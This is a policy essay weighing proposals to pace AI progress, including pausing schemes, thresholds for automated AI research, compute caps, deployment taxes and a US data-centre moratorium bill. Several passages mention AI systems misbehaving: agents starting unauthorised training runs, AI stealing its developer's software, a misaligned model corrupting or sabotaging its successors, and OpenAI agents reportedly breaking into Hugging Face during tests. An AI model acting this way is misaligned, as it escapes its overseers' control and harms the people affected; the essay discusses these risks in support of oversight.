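Other technologies offer some evidence. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pattern in which an outside event halts progress while a key input keeps improving, and rapid growth follows when the halt ends.

It found one near match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. The first record-breaking jet car started two years of very rapid gains, but these did not quite reach the old trend and soon faded. Few people were spending much money on very fast cars, so the long delay may partly reflect a lack of interest.

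Fibre-optic cables returned to their earlier trend after a standstill, but the standstill was caused by a technical problem that engineers then solved, so the case provides little evidence about a legal limit. American alcohol prohibition is a closer example of a ban that was completely reversed. Production methods had improved in the meantime, yet people drank less afterwards than before. AI Impacts could not find the cost figures that would settle the matter. According to a later comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

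This evidence makes a full rebound look unusual. But it is weaker than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because few of the graphs can have covered a pause that was imposed from outside and later fully lifted. A reader of the AI Impacts article also objected that many technologies are limited mainly by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, we should expect an overhang in AI.

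Software overhang might grow more slowly under a compute ceiling than past trends imply. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes may account for most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so they appeared to yield steady progress partly because developers kept using more compute. A ceiling would remove that part of the growth. The finding relies on extrapolation, and the exact gains are sensitive to how well the older networks would have scaled.

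Researchers also sometimes have to train large models to develop an improvement, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning models, which would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model, however much research went into them.

But dependence on scale can also make the jump after a limit larger. An improvement that looks modest under the ceiling may prove large in a bigger training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the capability gained from better algorithms could grow substantially with the compute budget. Measuring this would require comparing models at very different training scales, which the paper leaves for future work. The 2025 results therefore weaken the simple forecast of the overhang but don't provide a better one.

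Two further replies concern hardware. The first is that a long limit would reduce demand for AI chips, because AI developers are among their main buyers. Jet engines, by contrast, improved regardless of what happened to the land speed record, because extremely fast cars account for almost none of the market for them. felipecalerof thinks that six months would make no difference, but that five years of capped research could slow hardware progress noticeably, because chipmakers learn by producing in volume. The second reply is that AI companies are already short of compute. They would use chips that could not go into larger training runs to serve customers, so fewer would pile up unused.

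These replies conflict, because if customers buy every chip that developers give up, demand stays high and chipmakers have little reason to slow production. Companies could also move many of those chips back to training when the limit ends. felipecalerof admits being unsure about all of this, since it depends on how strongly chip production responds to demand and on investments companies have already promised.

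AI Impacts also doubts that a ban would end on schedule and without lasting effects. Legislators find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them, temporary bans tend to get extended, and some restrictions usually survive. In the meantime, investors and students turn to other fields, and students are slower to return. This seems plausible for a law that lasts years but hardly applies to a voluntary six-month pause. OpenAI's 11-day halt in 2026 ended without these problems.

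The best argument for an early pause may be the habits and institutions it would leave behind, more than the months it adds. The Future of Life Institute hoped that labs would get used to coordinating and that governments would start building regulators and ways to monitor compute, all of which would still exist when the critical window arrived. Its letter soon had a small result, as UNESCO used it to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. No pause took place, so it is unknown whether one would have achieved more. Carlsmith also wants governments to "build the brakes" before they need them, but he doubts that a single pause is the right model. He would apply the same restraints again at each new level of capability and have people decide each time whether waiting longer is still worthwhile.

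## Limiting only the riskiest automated research

The narrowest proposals would slow only a few kinds of automated research. An August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that experts first specify which automated AI R&D activities could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work.

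Some of these resources would go to deployment, including new applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rest would go to making AI models safer or society more resilient to them. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It mainly wants to keep leaps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos from happening every week or day.

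IFP is less clear about how the resources would move, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where they go at all. The closest it comes to a mechanism is proposing that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, be able to sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. CAISI would also write guidelines with risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. But crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of such a move. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines, and it thinks they are useful mainly for the planning involved.

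It offers a few thresholds only as illustrations. One is a rate of improvement from one model to the next, on tests that models have not yet mastered. Others depend on a particular danger: an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, helps to make an effective biological weapon with cheap commercial equipment, or causes more than a set amount of harm by misbehaving. Most of these describe a disaster or the moment just before one. A company that waited for a working code-breaking algorithm would discover only afterward that it had gone too far.

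Most of the 23 recommendations prepare for a decision to pace:

- Companies would publish how they divide compute among training, experiments and customers, and how often people review the AI's work (recommendation 1). Congress would require incident reports and protect whistleblowers (2).
- CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and place staff inside the companies (3).
- Government and industry would develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing, using prizes, shared test hardware and a pilot data centre that outsiders can check (7 to 12).
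- The government would invest in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics (13 and 14), which IFP thinks would raise the level of AI capability at which pacing becomes necessary.
- Export controls, better security and more electricity would lengthen the US lead over China (15 to 21). IFP puts the lead at about eight months and thinks it could exceed two years in the best case, which would give American companies time to slow down before a Chinese rival caught up.

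The remaining recommendations cover the guidelines themselves (6), the work of government agencies (4 and 5) and talks with China and other countries (22 and 23).

### Why wait for a trigger

IFP makes the slowdown conditional because it finds good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, but much weaker evidence that this speeds up AI progress. It reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. In an open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. In a simple forecast, METR predicts that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

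The effect on progress is harder to see. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models set a new, steeper trend in capability, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Companies might need full automation just to keep up the current rate of progress if discoveries become harder to make or compute for experiments runs short. Progress in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers, may also fail to carry over to messier work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is on its way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

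An unconditional slowdown would delay economic growth and new medicines whether or not the danger turned out to be real. IFP therefore wants measures that do little harm, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never materialise. It also hopes that concrete thresholds will let the two camps compromise, much as sceptics could accept the nine-month rule. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the trigger firing in time. If it fires late, the preceding months of unrestricted research will have added risk.

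### Pausing after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, the older scheme that ties a pause to failed safety tests, has five steps. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, set them out in 2023:

1. Developers or outside specialists test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or finding flaws in software.
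2. If a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The cycle repeats each time a model fails. Developers stop training, fine-tuning and releasing the model, and stop developing and releasing similar ones. They also restrict access to similar models they have already released. This is impossible if people have downloaded the models, so participants would have to give up releasing frontier models openly. Developers also stop publishing related research, to keep others from quickly building models with the same capability. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that the research itself should stop. They repeat earlier advice that developers should decide in advance which other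 projects would use the idle chips, which resembles IFP's plan for moving resources.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they agree among themselves when to pause. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several companies, which have all agreed to pause if any model fails. The fourth is a legal duty to test and pause. Without such a law or a binding contract, checking compliance depends on what companies choose to allow, such as a programme for whistleblowers or an auditor who can read documents and interview staff.

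The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could pass on news of a failed test, which would avoid some of the difficulty. A legal duty should avoid more of it, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. IFP recommends antitrust protection for companies that share intelligence about attempts to copy American models, but not for companies that agree to slow down.

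The scheme also leaves its two hardest definitions open. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a capability must be for a model to fail. A high bar avoids needless pauses but may let a dangerous model through. They also do not settle what makes two models similar, which could be their design, size, training data or compute. Competitors could carry on with a model that has the same dangerous capability if the definition is narrow, but every failure would stop most of the industry if it is broad.

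### Thresholds for automated research

Tests of single models also give little information about how fast a company is improving its AI. A company's models could pass every test and still be improving faster than anyone could make them safe. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note from a research nonprofit, therefore proposes a threshold based on speed. It classes AI as very dangerous once the AI could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23.

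Suppose a company's research used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every 12 months. If that research went three times as fast, the compute needed would halve every four months, so after a year the same chips would provide eight times as much effective compute. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system.

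The company would pause earlier, when progress doubled in speed, unless it already had strong protections. The threshold is three years' worth of progress within 18 months if AI is a plausible cause, or one year's worth within six months if AI is very likely the cause. In late 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is close to this level if the pace lasts.

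Progress might also jump from normal speed to triple speed before these measurements detected any change. As a backup, Forethought suggests testing whether a model can do AI research tasks alone. For example, a company might argue that a model that can do fewer than five of ten such tasks will not speed up research much. If a model passes the test but the company doubts that it is dangerous, it would pause, give a few employees access to the model and measure their productivity in a randomised trial.

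The protections include security that could withstand a hostile state, monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve any decision to advance rapidly. The company would also set itself a speed limit, which it could break if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, nearly every company would be tempted to claim this exception.

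*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses two other thresholds, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains, tests and safeguards its models, even if AI does most of the work. The company should also have tools that detect agents misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

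The second threshold concerns AI agents that could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, say within a year, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people. To meet it, they would have to need less than 100 times a frontier developer's training compute and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, a company should promptly tell its government about any new catastrophic risk, and its security should stop both outsiders and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

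These four safeguards restrict how a company automates research but don't limit how much it automates. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that began preparing when it reached the threshold would be far too late. IFP's plan has the same problem, because a threshold is useful only if the response is ready when somebody crosses it.

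### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues gave such limits more prominent support. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper recommends these limits only as options for policymakers to consider. Governments might let a company continue automated research only if it monitors that research properly, or if its models' capabilities grow by no more than a set amount in a given period. The paper also suggests preparing ways to pause particular AI R&D workloads in data centres and running some automated research on isolated networks.

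The official summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, is blunter and lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the priorities. But the paper gives no number for the limit and no order for imposing the measures. It leaves a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so nobody could yet use such an explosion as a trigger. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their companies.

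Its calculations suggest that a trigger might leave little time to act. Once AI does all the research, better software provides more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further, but new ideas also become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these effects as a number, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

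By the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks.

By the same formula, progress would go from double to triple speed in about three months. Forethought's quicker test averages over six months, so it would fire only when progress was nearly three times as fast as normal. The 18-month test would fire only when it was at least six times as fast. This assumes that progress keeps its normal pace until AI takes over all the research at once. If acceleration built up gradually, as it has probably begun to, the tests would give more warning.

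The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values extends below 1, so progress might slow down instead. The data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from the extra compute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because it requires the time from one AI system to its successor to shrink rapidly towards zero. A rule that makes companies wait before using a new model for AI research would set a minimum for that time.

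### Whether anyone could see it

A narrow limit can also fail by covering the wrong activity. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking cybersecurity tests, not designing their successors. A limit on automated research would not have applied to them unless it defined automated research to include such tests.

Even with a good definition, someone has to detect the restricted research. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Power meters on a data centre can help detect large training runs, which draw power in big synchronised peaks, while inference draws less power and draws it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that metering works well when nobody tries to hide the training, but it may fail if someone deliberately disguises it. Metering would also miss AI agents doing research, because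 they run on inference.

IFP's plan depends on knowing the purpose of research, which is the hardest thing to check. It would have companies move resources from dangerous research to safety research, but both may involve the same kinds of training and experiments. IFP concedes that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only for alignment "may be impossible to verify in principle". Forethought also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate alignment work from other work. Some projects serve both purposes, so they would be hard to classify even if no company deliberately relabelled its work.

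The speed of progress is hard to measure too. The estimates of algorithmic progress cited in *The Closing Window* range from 1.6 to 5.9 doublings a year, a wider spread than the tripling that Forethought wants companies to detect. A company that applied one method consistently to its own records should get a more reliable measure, but it would be assessing itself.

These problems look manageable within one country. Auditors can read research plans, employees can report violations, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology. That threat probably would not be enough between rivals such as the US and China. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

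None of these proposals specifies a wider limit that would follow if the narrow one failed. IFP warns that, without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". A reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, as well as intelligence agencies watching for cheating. Forethought thinks that a global pause may be necessary if nobody finds a way to keep aligning ever more capable systems. Clymer and colleagues suggest new legal powers for rapid intervention, and Chan and colleagues want emergency plans ready in advance. These proposals leave a large gap between redirecting a few research projects and shutting down data centres. A cap on total research compute would fall in between, and inspectors would not have to judge how dangerous each project was.

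## Caps on research compute combined with taxes on deployment

In June 2026 felipecalerof proposed a cap of this kind as part of a plan with four instruments:

- a hard cap on the R&D compute each company may use in a year
- a progressive tax below the cap, so that each further unit of R&D compute costs more than the last
- a ceiling on any single training run, as a backstop
- a separate tax on deployment that rises with the capability of the model

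felipecalerof is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, and gives no figures for the limits. Some invented ones show how the first three would fit together. A company might use 10²⁷ FLOP of R&D compute a year tax-free, which would exempt small firms. Beyond that it would pay a rising rate for every additional FLOP, and at 10²⁸ it would have to stop. No single training run could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, so the company couldn't spend its whole allowance on one giant model.

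The effects of the cap on R&D would appear slowly, since fewer experiments this year mean fewer new methods in later years. The ceiling on training runs would immediately limit how much capability a company could gain from scaling up training alone.

### Why research compute is the main target

felipecalerof concentrates on R&D compute because most improvements in algorithms come from experiments inside the companies. The estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute comes from Epoch AI and covers OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. To get this split, Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Epoch AI has called similar figures for OpenAI's R&D compute "quite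 uncertain" because they rest on a news outlet's projections.

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, have since disclosed their R&D compute spending while preparing to list on the stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of the company's training total comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

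All three estimates are in dollars, whereas felipecalerof's cap would count FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. If it bought half as many, final runs that took 10% of spending would use about 18% of the FLOP. A company that put its whole allowance into one run could then use about 5.5 times its usual total for final training, rather than ten times. The backstop would still be necessary. The case for limiting R&D compute doesn't depend on the exact share either, as long as most of the experiments happen outside final runs.

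### Caps for sudden harm, taxes for gradual harm

Caps are preferable against sudden harm and taxes against gradual harm because a small mistake in setting a tax has different consequences in each case. If harm grows smoothly, a tax that is slightly too low results in slightly too much research, but if harm jumps at some point, the same mistake could let a company past that point. felipecalerof therefore relies on the cap against misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and on the tax against broader social harms that people need time to adapt to.

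However, nobody knows where the jump lies, and a yearly cap on R&D compute only slows capability growth, so capability could still pass the dangerous point later. felipecalerof replies that slower growth gives tests a chance to catch a dangerous capability as it emerges, so the cap protects people only if the tests work.

The tax would also have to be very high to slow the leading companies much. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If a tax had doubled the price of all that compute, OpenAI could still have bought about 50% more than in 2025 with the same $50 billion.

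Taxes normally let the most valuable work continue. But if AI systems become good at improving AI, companies may pay the most for the research that worries people most. felipecalerof accepts this exception, and it is a good reason to put a hard cap above the tax.

A third possibility is cap-and-trade, which some governments use for carbon emissions. The government sets a total limit, and companies trade permits within it. This works for carbon because a tonne does the same harm wherever a company emits it. A FLOP used for frontier research is more dangerous than one used by a small startup, so if the startup sold its permits to a frontier developer, the danger would rise even though total compute stayed the same.

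### Slowing job losses with a deployment tax

Limits on research would do little about job losses in the short run, because employers could keep finding new uses for existing models. felipecalerof would slow the spread of these uses with a tax on inference. The simplest version is a flat charge per *token* (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), but this would fall equally on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. felipecalerof's tax would instead rise with capability, on the assumption that more powerful systems are more likely to replace people.

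The assumption may be wrong, since automation also creates new tasks. felipecalerof would therefore let the form of the tax depend on what happens in the economy. A flat tax is better if job losses depend on total AI use rather than model capability, and there should be no tax if AI doesn't replace workers. These cases could be hard to tell apart, because even AI that helps workers can eliminate jobs if a few people become so productive that they displace everyone else.

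The effect would also vary between jobs. Suppose a task costs an employer $10 in wages. If AI does it for $9, a tax of just over 11% makes the worker cheaper again, but if AI does it for $1, the tax would have to exceed 900%. The tax would mainly protect jobs that AI can do only slightly more cheaply, and would protect fewer of them as inference got cheaper. But it would raise revenue, perhaps just as wage tax revenue was falling.

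felipecalerof admits two serious problems. First, regulators have no good measure of which systems are most capable. The compute a model uses per query is an imperfect one, because more efficient methods can deliver the same capability with less compute.

Second, employers can switch to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. This limits how high the tax can go, and if these models are good enough to replace workers, the tax can't prevent that. Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year. If so, a high tax would delay the use of each new capability by a year at most. A government could also tax cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers, but it could hardly meter a model on an office computer.

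### How the limits would change over time

felipecalerof wants the caps to rise at a rate that regulators can adjust. Suppose companies would otherwise triple their R&D compute every year, and the cap allows growth of 50%. After three years they would have 3.4 times as much as at the start, instead of 27 times. Research would continue, but with an eighth of the compute it would have had, and the overhang would be growing.

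felipecalerof presents a preset schedule and automatic circuit-breakers as separate remedies for slow decisions by a central body, but they could work together. The schedule could set the normal rate, and the circuit-breakers could tighten the limits if, say, test scores began to rise too fast.

Companies could also earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case showing that they can manage faster growth, which would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety research. But such a case has to cover models that don't exist yet, so it is harder to make and to check than a case for one finished model.

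Regulators could end the slowdown by lifting the limits once further preparation brought little benefit, or by slowly raising a training ceiling until it reached the largest run that is physically practical. The second approach would leave companies with little to catch up on. If new dangers kept appearing, the slowdown might have to be permanent. felipecalerof leaves open what evidence regulators should use to decide when to lift the limits and how quickly.

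A government would also have to choose how strict the caps and taxes should be at first. A weak version would meet less political resistance, and the government could tighten it if the evidence got worse or relax it if the risk turned out to be smaller than expected. felipecalerof presents the worry that a government would overuse such a tool as an argument for not building it until it is truly necessary, but also thinks the technical and political machinery must be ready ahead of time.

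A staged slowdown could begin with compulsory reports on test results, how companies divide compute between research and deployment, and how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Officials would gain practice without gaining the power to limit anything. A cap set well above what any company uses would offer similar practice, but it would reveal little about cheating because no company would yet have a reason to cheat.

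### Ways around the limits

Splitting into several firms would save a company tax as well as multiply its allowance, so even companies well below the cap would have a reason to split. With the invented figures above, a company that used 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year could split into eight equal firms and owe nothing. felipecalerof would need a rule that adds up the compute of related firms. Such a rule could cover firms with a common owner but would miss independent firms that quietly shared results.

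Relabelling research as inference is harder to prevent. felipecalerof's rough check subtracts inference from all the compute a company owns. It would have failed for OpenAI in 2024, which rented nearly all the AI compute it used. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Inspectors would therefore also need cloud providers' records.

Even with good records, small measurement errors can hide a lot of research. If 70% of a company's compute serves customers and inspectors overestimate that amount by a tenth, they miss nearly a quarter of its research compute. The deployment tax would help a little, because the company would owe tax on any research compute it passed off as customer service. But a company at its cap would have no legal way to get more research compute, so it might be glad to pay the tax.

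Even if everyone obeys, a cap on each company restrains only the leaders, which lets followers catch up. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai did over a slightly later 12 months, and 35 times as much as MiniMax did. A cap that halved OpenAI's spending would still have let Z.ai and MiniMax increase theirs more than tenfold.

Followers can also skip some of the costly experiments by copying what works. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. They expect followers to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs, and MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not. felipecalerof thinks that if ideas spread easily, governments may need a cap on the whole field as well as caps on individual companies. Governments would then have to decide how to divide the total.

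Catching up matters even more between countries. felipecalerof thinks the US could slow down alone if its lead over China grew large enough, but capping the leading American developers would shrink that lead, so the plan would be easier to sustain under an international agreement. felipecalerof considers such an agreement possible if political opinion shifts.

### The data-centre moratorium bill

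Inspectors can spot a new data centre far more easily than they can tell whether its computing is used for research or customer service. A bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on 25 March 2026 starts with data centres, a broad input to AI. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

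The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

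The freeze would end only when Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share the companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let nearby communities reject them. The bill has no intermediate steps, so proof that AI was safe would not lift the freeze until Congress had also met the other conditions, such as those on electricity bills.

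In March most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium on AI data centres, and the bill was unlikely to advance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The same day Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium. A week later the committee was preparing to vote on data-centre legislation but was still not considering a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

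The November midterm elections improved its prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and voters backed restrictions on data centres in nearly all of the dozens of local ballot measures. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports an exit poll in which 76% opposed building a new data centre in their community. That is evidence of local opposition to the buildings, but only weak evidence of how fast people want AI to advance.

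On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new*, 2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar proposal in the next Congress but doesn't know how much support it will gain (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto such a bill, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

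Congress is also considering taxes on data centres. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% tax on their gross revenue, and Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax with a higher rate for data centres that the largest cloud companies use. Neither tax would rise with the models' capability or distinguish research from serving customers.

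Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue that a moratorium would give lawmakers time to understand AI and protect workers. It would also slow the build-up of hardware, which a ceiling on training runs does not limit. Opponents fear losing to China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. The export ban would deny China some American technology, but not the chips it makes itself. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would slow critical online services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. Existing data centres would keep running, so the harm to services would come mainly from preventing growth.

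felipecalerof shares the objection of IFP that a freeze would hold back useful AI along with research, and adds that it would deprive institutions of a chance to adapt to AI while it is still fairly weak.

A freeze might not slow frontier research much at first. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so the richest developers could outbid other users for existing capacity. They could also move their own chips from serving customers to research, which the bill would allow.

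## A sequence of limits for US companies

The moratorium bill would let companies move chips from serving customers to research. The AI Futures Project would restrict exactly that, by telling companies how to divide their compute. The group published its proposal on 5 August 2026, after most of a week's brainstorming, and calls it tentative. It gives the US government four options:

1. A temporary halt to improving frontier models. Companies would have to use all their compute for outside customers' inference.
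2. Minimum compute shares. For example, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish.
3. A model-age rule. Companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A risk ceiling. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a set level.

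The group would take these roughly in order, but would choose either the compute shares or the model-age rule, not both.

The options are ordered from easiest to hardest to administer, so a government that followed the order might begin by stopping all frontier training and then let companies resume under more selective rules. The opposite approach starts with a narrow limit, such as IFP's thresholds for risky automated research, and widens it if it fails.

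A halt comes first because inspectors don't have to judge which research is dangerous if all of it has to stop. The group sees the halt as a stopgap until the government can run a system that allows training, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. The risk ceiling comes last because finding and organising competent assessors would take time, although in August the group thought it would be the best system if done well.

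This order makes sense in an emergency, when a badly designed selective rule could do more harm than losing a few months of progress. In calmer times, it puts the most politically difficult step first. The group's separate advice for the present is much milder: the government and companies should try out all the options, above all a minimum share of 5 to 20% for safety research. Piloting that minimum would do the most direct good, and the rules on what to publish need testing. Setting up the checks without enforcing any limit would be an even weaker start.

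The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be right from about the milestone it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

### Dividing up the compute

Under the halt, compute that customers did not use would have to stand idle. Companies could not train frontier models, but they might generate data for later training, and their staff could keep finding ways to make inference cheaper. Both activities would add to the overhang. A strict halt would also stop safety experiments. The group would like to exempt these experiments if possible, but admits they are hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

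The compute shares would let research resume on a small scale. With 70% for customers and 25% for safety, a company could use the remaining 5% as it liked. It could easily get around this limit by having a friendly outside firm use its models to produce training data and send it back, because that compute would count toward the customer share. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers.

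The group would have companies publish the work done with their safety share, because safety research is hard to separate from capability research. A company that used the share to improve its models would pay for all the compute, while its competitors got the results free. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, without having to decide what it was for.

However, a company that has to publish everything will keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, so those experiments may teach researchers little about its newest models. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it to about 25% once the rules worked.

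Publication weakens the motive for capability research but does not prevent capability progress. An honest safety project can still produce a method that makes models more capable, and once the method is published, every company can use it.

### Doing research with older models

The model-age rule would restrict which AI systems take part in research but let companies decide how much compute to use. It would delay when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get a new model before the company's researchers could use it in their work, which would give outsiders more time to notice problems.

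A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised two difficulties. Companies keep adjusting a model after its main training, so it is unclear when the nine months begin. Capabilities might also build up without enough real-world feedback on alignment. The second problem seems less serious if companies release their models during the wait, but the rule does not require this.

The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. Each exemption gives companies another way to disguise forbidden work, so the group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse. It could also combine the rule with a published share of compute for safety research, and ban safety research on all other compute.

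### How much time the options would buy

The group estimated the effects with its AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over research. For the compute shares, it assumed that the limits begin when companies reach Automated Coder. In this scenario, companies put the free 5% into capability work, and useful findings from safety research are worth another 5%, as if capability research got 10% of all compute.

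Reducing capability work to 10% of a company's compute would be a deep cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives an example of an unrestricted company that spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities. Safety research can also improve capabilities, though how much is a guess. If half the safety share in effect went to capability work, the total for capabilities would be 17.5% instead of 10%.

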